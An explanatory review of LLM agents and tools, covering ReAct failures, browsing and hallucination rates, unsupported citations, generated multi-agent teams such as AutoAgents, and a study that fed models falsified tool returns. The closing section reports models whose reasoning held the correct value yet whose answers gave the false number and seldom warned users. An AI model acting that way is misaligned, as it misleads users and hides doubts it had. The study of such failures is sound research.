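| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then the vote if ReAct doesn't finish | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, then ReAct if fewer than half the chains agree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

Searching helped on FEVER but was slightly worse than memory on HotPotQA. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read samples of right and wrong HotPotQA answers from each method, 200 in all, and labelled them by hand. The wrong answers fell into these groups:

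| Type of failure | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Reasoning error | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | n/a | 23% |
| Right answer in different words from the key | 28% | 29% |

These are shares of the failures, and both methods failed on about 70% of the questions. As a share of all questions, invented facts cost chain of thought about 40 points. ReAct removed that loss, but its additional reasoning errors cost about 23 points and its failed searches about 17, so the gains and losses cancel almost exactly. (This is a rough conversion, since it extrapolates from about 50 wrong answers per method.)

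Yao and colleagues blame the extra reasoning errors on the fixed alternation of thoughts and actions, which gave the model less freedom in how it reasoned. A common failure was a loop in which PaLM repeated the same thought and search. But only 6% of ReAct's correct answers contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain of thought.

These scores are out of date, because PaLM learned to search from six examples in a prompt, while developers now train models to browse. Later work also cast doubt on some of ReAct's other results, including its largest reported gain. This was on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, where ReAct beat specially trained agents by 34 points. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success in such games to prompt examples that closely resemble the test tasks, and reports that small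 changes to the examples, such as synonyms, can undo that success. This criticism concerns planning and doesn't affect the labelled failures on HotPotQA.

### The AutoAgents search agent

AutoLLM presented its agent as a proof of concept for what good prompts alone could achieve. The agent runs on OpenAI's models. To use it, the user installs the code, supplies an OpenAI key and types a question into a browser. The other two example questions ask for a children's film showing near Sunnyvale, with showtimes and a ticket link, and for the current mortgage rate compared with the past two years. No model could answer these two from memory, though it might well know the presidents' ages.

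AutoLLM called the release a first step towards its own open 7-billion-parameter model trained to search. Its roadmap also lists a dataset of search tasks, more tools, search over a user's own documents, and multi-turn conversations. The ReAct experiments gave some reason to think a small model could work. When Yao and colleagues trained PaLM 8B on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, it beat every prompting method on the much larger PaLM 62B.

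AutoLLM's description of the project includes no test scores for the agent or the planned model. The project shows what prompts could do in 2023 but gives no evidence on reliability. Its examples would also be hard to grade, because correct answers about showtimes change within days. Yao and colleagues found some outdated answers even in HotPotQA's answer key. Later systems such as *MindSearch* divide a question among several searching agents.

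### Factual errors with and without browsing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has one of the clearest comparisons of the same models with and without web access. OpenAI asked for long answers on LongFact, which covers broad concepts and specific objects such as people or places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. Its o3 model then listed the factual claims in each answer and used a browser to check them. The card's charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, have these shares of false claims, first without browsing and then with it:

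| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing removed about three quarters of GPT-5's false claims in biographies and even more of o4-mini's. On FActScore, o4-mini was 34 points worse than GPT-5 without browsing but only 4 points worse with it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in spotting factual errors in text, where web search helped weaker models more but didn't always bring them level with the best. Browsing changed little on broad concepts, which models can mostly recall without it, and o4-mini did slightly worse with it.

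Biographies of notable people are easy to check with a search engine. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports results on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. With browsing on, GPT-5 thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and o3 got 12.7% wrong. About one GPT-5 answer in 20 contained a major error. Human checkers agreed with the automatic grader on only 75% of claims, but when OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, the grader tended to be right.

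The evidence is thinner for newer models. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking gets under 1% of claims wrong with browsing in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead report results from rerunning conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. These conversations are hard by design, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and neither card's section on hallucinations compares browsing on with browsing off. In Anthropic's tests on factual questions without web access, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

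### Citations that don't support the claim

Short factual questions are no longer very useful to developers for evaluating models that search. GPT-5 thinking answers 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web. With web access, it answers 95.1% correctly, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). About 3% of SimpleQA's questions are probably faulty, so there is almost no room for improvement.

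Fan and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Half the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second model asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge then finds the sources, reads them in full where it can, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it uses packages or functions that don't exist.

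The table has the hallucination rates without search and then with it:

| Area | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's rate and cut GPT-5.2's by over a quarter. The rate rose in two cells, by 2 and 3 points, which could be chance with samples of this size.

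These results differ greatly from OpenAI's figure of under 1% for the same GPT-5.2 Thinking, but HalluHard's questions are much more obscure, and the two tests count different things. OpenAI's grader looked for false claims, whereas HalluHard also counts a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination. OpenAI's measure is more relevant to someone who only wants the fact, while HalluHard's is more relevant to a lawyer or researcher who needs to rely on the citation.

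On about 120 claims, their judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Rates near 30% could therefore be off by several points.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also measured wrong references separately from unsupported claims. With search, the share of claims with a nonexistent or wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. With search, then, the models usually cited real sources but still often described them incorrectly.

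Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim about SimpleQA that cites the right paper but describes the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss the error.

One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so they probably gave a real title and filled in the details from memory or guesswork. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, and Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between them. If so, Opus did better partly because it chose sources that are easier to read. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer also turned up again later in the conversation.

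Everyday search products have the same problem at a lower rate. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, describes an analysis in which one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited source. Invented links are easier to catch than unsupported claims, although a dead page can look like an invented one. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), researchers look for archived copies and label a link without one as likely invented.

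### Wrong pages, empty searches and lost answers

A model that reads a bad page accurately still gives a wrong answer. The page may be out of date, like the pre-2021 list of presidents, or false from the start. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that four AI search tools cited a concept that researchers had invented and posted online. The search can also go wrong before it returns any page. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test in which six models with web search were asked about BBC news reports. A mistaken name in a question makes a correct answer less likely, presumably because the model then searches for the wrong person.

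When a search finds nothing useful, the model has to try another query, answer from memory or admit that it doesn't know. PaLM often did none of these, and Yao and colleagues found that an uninformative result derailed its reasoning. On HotPotQA, they stopped ReAct after seven steps if it had not reached an answer, and used the majority vote among the model's answers from memory instead. This raised accuracy from 27.4% to 35.1%, so PaLM could answer many questions from memory after the search got stuck.

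Search can also replace a correct remembered answer with a wrong one. Let $m$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory, $r$ the chance that searching corrects a wrong answer, and $d$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

$$\text{gain from searching} = (1 - m)\,r - m\,d$$

On SimpleQA, GPT-5 thinking starts at 55%, so there are plenty of wrong answers to correct and a small $d$ hardly matters. But if a model already knows 90% of the answers, searching helps only when $r$ is more than nine times $d$. A fairly careful searcher with $r = 0.4$ and $d = 0.05$ would lose half a point of accuracy. This may be what happened to the Qwen3 models that lost accuracy on GPQA when Żywot and colleagues gave them web search and other tools.

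Models are not good at detecting when their memory is unreliable, so it is hard to have them search only when they need to. In another of Fan and colleagues' experiments, models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about real ones that were obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains just enough about obscure items to prompt a guess.

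Yao and colleagues had the model search when fewer than half of 21 chains agreed on an answer, a rule that doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it knows. It worked best on FEVER, where it scored 64.6%, compared with 60.4% for voting among the chains alone and 60.9% for ReAct alone. The rule fails when the chains agree on an outdated answer. A model whose training data ends before January 2025 would name Biden as the current president in nearly every chain, so the rule wouldn't trigger a search.

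## AutoAgents: generating a team of agents for each task

An agent can also hand part of a task to another model. The AutoAgents team generator, which Chen and colleagues presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2024, divides the whole task among several specialists. One model writes the specialists' descriptions and then plays each of them in turn. The system shares only its name with the AutoAgents search agent.

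Most earlier multi-agent systems used roles that people wrote by hand. MetaGPT, for example, has a fixed set of roles for developing software. Chen and colleagues wanted a system that could write suitable roles for any task.

### Drafting the team

AutoAgents has four predefined agents, each GPT-4 with a long fixed prompt. The Planner generates the team and the plan, the Agent Observer criticises the team, the Plan Observer criticises the plan, and the Action Observer later coordinates the work.

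For each new agent, the Planner writes a record in JSON with four main parts:

- The prompt tells the agent who it is, what its goal is and which limits it must respect.
- The description sets out the agent's expertise, so that the observers can check whether it suits the task.
- The toolset lists the tools the agent may use. The Planner has to choose from a fixed list, and it gives each agent only some of them, to keep the choice simple.
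- The suggestions cover how to approach the work and what to hand over at the end.

The Planner also writes a numbered plan that lists the agents responsible for each step, the input they need and the output they should produce. Its instructions require a Language Expert, an agent with no tools that writes the final answer.

The Agent Observer looks for missing parts, overlapping or absent roles, and tools that aren't on the list. The Plan Observer checks that every step has an agent and that each step's output matches what the next one needs. The Planner revises after each set of comments, for at most three rounds. When the task was to write a Tetris game, the Planner first proposed only programmers, then added experts in game design, interface design and testing after the observers commented. Chen and colleagues don't test whether the larger team wrote a better game.

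### One task through the algorithm

The published algorithm comes down to this:

```
Planner drafts the agents and the plan
repeat up to 3 times, or until the observers have no suggestions:
    Agent Observer comments; Planner revises the agents
    Plan Observer comments; Planner revises the plan
for each step in the plan:
    Action Observer assigns the step and copies out what it needs
    repeat up to 5 times, or until the step is finished:
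        each assigned agent works on the step
    save the step's result
return the result of the last step
```

In one example, the task is to write a short story about *The Lion King* that includes the answers to five trivia questions: when in 1969 Neil Armstrong first set foot on the Moon, who had a number one with "Downtown", who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival, whose secretary Della Street was, and which singer was "Sweet and Innocent" and "Too Young".

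The plan has four steps. A Historical Facts Expert answers the questions, a Storytelling Expert writes a story around the answers, and a Language Expert reviews the story and then writes the final response.

In the first step, the Historical Facts Expert lists 20 July, Petula Clark, Jimi Hendrix, Perry Mason and Donny Osmond. The Storytelling Expert has the baboon Rafiki tell the young lion Simba about each of them. The Language Expert decides that the story needs no revision and copies it out, then does the same in the last step, so half of the plan changes nothing.

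The agents share information through three kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds the drafts within a single step, and long-term memory holds the result of every finished step. Dynamic memory is the part of long-term memory that the Action Observer copies out for the next step. In another example, a story about *How to Train Your Dragon*, the writer's dynamic memory contains five facts from four historians, including that Arthur Ashe was the first black man to win the Wimbledon singles title.

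When one agent works on a step, it reads its own earlier attempts and continues from them, which Chen and colleagues call self-refinement. In collaborative refinement, two or more agents take turns and each reads what the others wrote. For a story about the film *Zootopia*, an agent called the Zootopia Expert wrote a long summary followed by the story, and another called the Historical Expert then repeated the story almost word for word without the summary.

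All these experts are the same GPT-4, so the Historical Facts Expert has no knowledge beyond GPT-4's own. Dividing the work can still help, since a model may recall an answer more reliably when it isn't also writing a story. But by the published algorithm, the *Lion King* story takes at least 11 calls to GPT-4 and could take 37, compared with one for a plain prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report the costs.

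### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. In one, the team of agents answered 80 open-ended questions. A language model acting as judge preferred the team's answers to those of GPT-4 alone in 76.3% of cases, and human volunteers preferred them in 62.5%. Against ChatGPT, the figures were 96.3% and 75%.

If each question produced one verdict, 62.5% means that people preferred the team on 50 of 80 questions. That result is unlikely to be chance, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 73%. The criteria also favoured the team. Volunteers rated helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and the Planner's instructions make the last step a request for a "helpful, relevant, accurate, and detailed" response. If GPT-4 working alone received only the question, some of the team's advantage may come from that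 request. In the example that Chen and colleagues print, about vaccines and herd immunity, the two answers make much the same points and the team's is longer.

The other experiment, Trivia Creative Writing, uses stories like the *Lion King* one. A program scores each story by the share of trivia answers it contains, counting any accepted wording. The main comparison is with Solo Performance Prompting, a 2023 method in which a single model invents several personas for a problem and writes their discussion. The last column below comes from the ablation, which used only the final 20 of the 100 stories.

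| Method | 100 stories, 5 questions each | 100 stories, 10 questions each | Last 20 stories, 5 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 74.6% | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| Chain of thought | 67.1% | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| AutoAgents | 82.0% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| AutoAgents without observers | n/a | n/a | 87.0% |
| AutoAgents without self-refinement | n/a | n/a | 87.0% |
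| AutoAgents without collaborative refinement | n/a | n/a | 88.0% |
| AutoAgents without dynamic memory | n/a | n/a | 89.0% |

AutoAgents gained 7.4 points over plain prompting with five questions and 8.3 points with ten. The paper's "10% improvement" is relative to the baseline score. Solo Performance Prompting gained 5.3 and 7.7 points using one model in dialogue with itself, so the generated team added 2.1 and 0.6 points. Chance alone could easily produce differences of that size between two methods on 500 or 1,000 questions.

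The paper also describes the results as evidence of superiority over AgentVerse, another system that generates its own agents, but neither experiment includes AgentVerse.

No experiment compares teams with and without tools, so we can't tell from the scores what the tools contributed. The trivia task tests what GPT-4 remembers, and the trivia examples printed in the paper include no tool calls. AutoAgents is designed to give each agent suitable tools, but the evidence for it is about dividing work between prompts.

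### An ablation that comes down to single answers

The ablation removes one component at a time, and the full system scores higher than every reduced version. But the test has 100 answers (20 stories with five questions each), so each percentage point is one answer. Removing the observers lowers the score by three answers, and removing dynamic memory lowers it by one. With a score near 90%, chance typically moves the total by about three answers. If none of the four components had any effect, the full system would still rank first of the five versions about one time in five.

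The baseline is also wrong for this comparison. A single run on 100 questions gives a whole-number percentage, so it can't give 74.6%. Plain prompting scored exactly 74.6% on all 100 stories, and Chen and colleagues appear to have carried that figure over. The 20.6% improvement they report therefore seems to come from comparing scores on two different sets of questions. The 84.4% for Solo Performance Prompting can't come from a single run either, though it could be an average over several.

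The last 20 stories also seem to have been easier for AutoAgents than the rest. If its 90 correct answers on those 100 questions come from the same run as its 82.0% on all 500, it got 320 of the other 400 right, or 80%.

### Generated teams against five samples from one model

A team makes many calls to the model, so it should be compared with a single agent that uses a similar amount of computation. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer systems that design their own teams, not including AutoAgents, with one model that wrote five chains of thought and took a majority vote. The tests used four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on expert science questions, hard mathematics, software repair and web research.

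The vote usually did at least as well as the teams, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better. Teams built from GPT-4o did worse than a single GPT-5.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then examined what the generated teams did. In DyLAN, a system that picks specialists for each question, the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so they had nothing to discuss. Agents scored 54.4% when they all had the same "assistant" role and 53.4% when they had specialist roles. In MAS-Zero, a verifier chooses among the candidate answers, and GPT-4o picked the first candidate in over 45% of cases. Half of the 14 final designs from another system, AFlow, ran one prompt three times and combined the results, which amounts to majority voting.

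The finding about roles matters most for AutoAgents because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, its agents also differ only in their prompts and tools. It suggests that calling GPT-4 a historian adds little when nothing else about the model changes. But the finding comes from one system, and a one-point difference doesn't show that specialist roles hurt.

#### A team that people designed

The researchers also built a task on which a team should do well. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of several investors, and asks which investor was the first (or last) able to reach a certain profit. Each investor's profit can be worked out separately, and most of the price data is irrelevant to any one investor.

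With five samples and a vote, GPT-5 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly. The best generated team scored 6.0 points higher at 1.9 times the cost. A team that Jwalapuram and colleagues designed by hand reached 96.5% for about the same cost as voting. In this team, one agent turns the question into a fixed structure, another extracts the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. A Python program passes the work between them, handles the investors in parallel and picks the winner.

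So a team can be far better than one agent when its structure fits the problem, and the generators didn't find that structure. The 39-point gain isn't all due to teamwork, though, because the Python program took over the coordination and the final comparison, as the interpreter takes over arithmetic in PAL. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of splitting the work. The designers had also built the problems, so they knew their structure. The same hand-made team raised the open model GPT-OSS-120B's score only from 26.1% to 36.1% and didn't help GPT-4o, which kept making retrieval and calculation mistakes within the steps.

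### Why messages lose information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team write from that material. Then

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about the other. Summarising can only lose information about the answer. If the Historical Facts Expert hesitated over the Moon landing date (it was already 21 July in Universal Time) and wrote only "July 20", the Storytelling Expert can't recover the doubt.

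The inequality assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly and that the messages contain nothing from outside $C$. Real models don't use their context perfectly when it is long or full of distractions, so a message that filters out the noise can be more useful than the original context. A sub-agent that runs a search adds information from outside $C$, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly.

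Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several facts in sequence. They compared a single agent with five team designs, giving each system the same total allowance of reasoning tokens. At 500 tokens, averaged over four models and two question sets, a single agent scored 39.0%, two debating agents 38.0%, a chain of agents 37.6%, and agents with different roles 36.5%. The teams were ahead at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning in either setup. Gemini also didn't keep strictly to its allowance, and its teams produced more visible reasoning than the single agent on the same nominal budget. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes a similar result from another group in 2026, in which single agents with the same tools and retrieved text often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

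### Which tasks divide well

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four team designs, all given the same tools and prompts, using up to nine models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the independent design, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In the centralized design, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it. In the decentralized design, the agents debate. The hybrid design has a coordinator and some direct messages between agents.

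| Task | One agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Averaged over all tasks and designs, the teams were 0.3% worse than a single agent. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news, so the financial questions divide naturally, but crafting an item in Minecraft doesn't. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item in three turns. The centralized team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

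Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are a small exception in the table. When the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks, the evidence is clear only that tasks that are easier for one agent are easier in general. The evidence that single-agent success changes the effect of team size, which the rule depends on, is only suggestive. How a task divides seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help. The study is also unclear about how many tokens each setup used. It says that teams and single agents had matched budgets, but elsewhere reports that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. If the teams did use more, their average result is worse than it looks.

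#### Small agents against a larger model

Żywot and colleagues gave Qwen3 models web search, Python and a file reader, and also tested a team of agents. A coordinator sends tasks to three sub-agents, one for each kind of tool, and keeps a short structured record of the results. The model that plans the work reasons explicitly in every row of the table.

| System | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
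| Qwen3-8B with direct tools | 21.8% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 13.0% |
| Team of Qwen3-8B agents | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with direct tools | 23.0% | 60.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |

The small team roughly matched a model four times as large and was faster, averaging 8.5 seconds per question against 34.3. One reason is that the coordinator reads only the question, its plan and a summary of progress so far, instead of the whole history.

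The team solved two more of the 165 tasks on GAIA, where tools matter most, than the same 8B model using the tools directly. Its large gains were on AIME (nine more problems out of 60) and GPQA. The coordinator made no tool calls on AIME and only five on GPQA, so the sub-agents did almost no work on either benchmark, and the gain must come from how the coordinator reasons on its own. Removing the structured record lowered the score to 36.7% on AIME and 50.5% on GPQA, which supports this explanation. On GAIA, sub-agents with 1.7 billion parameters did as well as ones with 8 billion.

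This is better evidence for planning first and keeping a tidy context than for teamwork, and a single agent can do both.

### How errors spread and where a team catches them

In the AutoAgents example, if the Historical Facts Expert got a date wrong, the error would go into long-term memory. The Action Observer's prompt requires it to pass on earlier information unchanged, so the Storytelling Expert would use the wrong date in the story. The Language Expert's instructions cover grammar, coherence and whether the story is engaging. Nothing in the example instructs it to check facts, although Chen and colleagues describe its reviews as guaranteeing accuracy.

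A reviewer helps if it catches more errors than it introduces. Kim and colleagues found that teams that used a coordinator or debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. In the centralized design, 8.3% of runs overlooked something established earlier, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. The independent design had no step that compared answers, and its error rates were close to a single agent's.

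More communication wasn't always better. The hybrid design had coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the centralized design. Its rounding errors also grew as they passed between agents.

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure estimates, from the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers are wrong. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, which is 1.18 times as many failures. For centralized teams the ratio is very close to 1, so the checking apparently only made up for the problems that coordination caused.

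Debate can also lead agents to abandon a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which pressure to agree during a debate suppressed correct minority views. A vote among independent reasoning chains avoids this because each chain is generated without access to the others.

#### A taxonomy of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of seven popular systems by reading records of their runs. They worked out 14 types of failure from 150 records, and human annotators agreed closely when they applied the types (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The full collection in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* has more than 1,600 annotated records. The types fall into three groups, with approximate shares from *Beyond the Leaderboard*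 (2026):

- Specification and design problems, such as vague roles or no rule for stopping, make up 42%.
- Misalignment between agents makes up 37%. One agent may withhold information, for example, or act on an assumption that another doesn't share.
- Failures of checking and stopping make up the remaining 21% or so.

The observers in AutoAgents address the first group by looking for vague roles and gaps in the plan before any work starts. The Language Expert that approves a story without checking its facts is an example of the last group. But some of the 14 types, such as repeating a step or ignoring the task's instructions, also happen to agents working alone, as when PaLM repeated its searches in the ReAct experiments. The shares describe how teams fail, but they don't measure how much of the failure comes from working as a team.

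Generating a team adds another way to fail, because the model has to describe the agents in a format that software can read. *MASLab* (2025) found that when AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, badly formatted output caused 57% of its failures on competition mathematics. The same problem also appears when AgentVerse recruits its agents. AutoAgents requires a similarly formatted description of every new agent, and Chen and colleagues say that it adapts poorly to models earlier than GPT-4.

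Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), conclude that better models alone won't remove these failures and that a team also needs to be well organised. The share-price experiment fits this conclusion, because even GPT-5 needed a well-designed team to do well.

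## What models do when a tool returns wrong or missing data

After a tool returns a result, the model still has to weigh it against what it knows and what it can work out. This separate reasoning step can go wrong even when the program or query was perfect. In the error budget, it is part of $u$, the chance that the model uses the return properly. Proper use is mostly copying when the return is right, but when a call has failed silently, the model has to notice the failure and then either find the answer another way or say that it doesn't have one.

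Suppose a model's own answer is right with probability $m$, the return is right with probability $c$, their mistakes are unrelated, and the two disagree. The odds that the return is right and the model wrong, rather than the reverse, are

$$\frac{c\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-c)}$$

The return is therefore more likely to be right than the model's own answer whenever $c$ exceeds $m$. If a model gets 90% of its multiplications right and an interpreter gets 99.9% right, the odds favor the interpreter by 111 to 1 when their answers differ, and the model should use the interpreter's answer. The content of the return can change those odds, though. If the product of two positive numbers comes back negative, there has been an error, however reliable the interpreter usually is.

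### Falsified returns from three tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how readily models accept false returns. They tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, and changed only the part of each return that mattered for the answer:

- With web search, the models answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a fixed wrong answer. For the question of who is chancellor of Germany, the plausible version named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. Other versions gave "11", which is the answer to a different question, or an invented person called Teslan Fengrave.
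- With a sub-agent, the models had to summarise documents they couldn't see, using a five-sentence report on each. The plausible version replaced one main claim with a false one. Another version kept the true claims and added a false one.
- With a code executor, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems. Software multiplied or divided every number that the program printed by a fixed factor, and flipped the sign in half of the problems. The factor was at most 2 in the mild version and between 2 and 101 in the gross one. With a factor of 1.2, a correct result of 200 became 240, 166.667, −240 or −166.667.

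The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the model's final answer contained the false content, out of the runs in which a tool returned it. A high adoption rate isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for rejecting what the tool returns. Yang and colleagues therefore also report the override rate, which is the adoption rate for only the items the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

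| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption, plausible or mild | Adoption, unrelated, added or gross | Override, plausible or mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 12.6% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 27.3% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

These are averages over the 14 models, which differ most on arithmetic. Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model, adopted 4.9% of the mildly wrong numbers, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but abandoned 49% to 60% of their correct answers when the executor returned a different one. All 14 models answered correctly without help that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to the monkey Albert II after receiving false search results.

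The models do check tool outputs to some extent. They adopted mildly wrong numbers 56.3% of the time when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was reversed. They also adopted them much less often for addition (13.0%) than for logarithms (57.1%), which are harder to estimate. In search, models adopted false answers more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change (76.6% against 59.7%), which is sensible because a remembered fact that changes quickly may be out of date. But on questions they had answered correctly from memory, the rate was about 55% for both kinds of fact.

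Part of the code result comes from the prompt, which instructs the model to use the tool to solve the problem. When six of the models had no tool and received the same false number in the user's message, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models could evidently do most of these sums but accepted the executor's result over their own. In search, the models adopted the false answer about as often from the user's message (77.4%) as from a tool return (75.4%).

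#### Stronger models and combined tools

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions, with plausible false results, to four stronger models:

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

They did somewhat better than the average of the 14, though Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than any of them on the full set (41.1% adoption and 21.3% override). Each model answered each question only once with search and once without, so the override rates are rough, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.8 runs from 26% to 54%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

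Errors compound when a task needs two tools. In one experiment, six models had to find a literary fact, look up the matching value in a table and do a calculation with it. When both tools returned correct data, the models got 98.4% of the tasks right using search and code, and 98.8% using a sub-agent and code. When both returns were false, accuracy fell to 19.8% and 26.2%, respectively. These figures are close to what one would expect if the models rejected each falsehood independently. With search, they rejected the false fact about 37% of the time and the false calculation about 47% of the time, which multiply to 18%.

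#### Reasoning that contains the right answer

A model may fail to notice that a tool result is wrong, or notice and use it anyway. To check this, Yang and colleagues read the reasoning behind answers that adopted a false result. With the code executor, two Qwen3 models that expose their full reasoning remarked on a conflict or a suspicious result in 88% and 96% of these cases, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Their final answers still gave the false number, and only 12 of 528 warned the user. Across all 14 models and both search and code, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning, and more than half of those warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B.

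There is less evidence from the other models because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of the reasoning, and often none at all. A remark about a conflict may also refer to rounding or formatting, and a model can mention the correct value in its reasoning without settling on it. Still, the two Qwen models often had the right number in their reasoning and erred when choosing which number to report.

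Models also tended to make more tool calls when tools returned false results, but these calls rarely helped. The distortion factor was the same on every run, so rerunning a program gave the same false number. A program that printed 1 would have revealed the exact factor.

### When trusting the tool is the right choice

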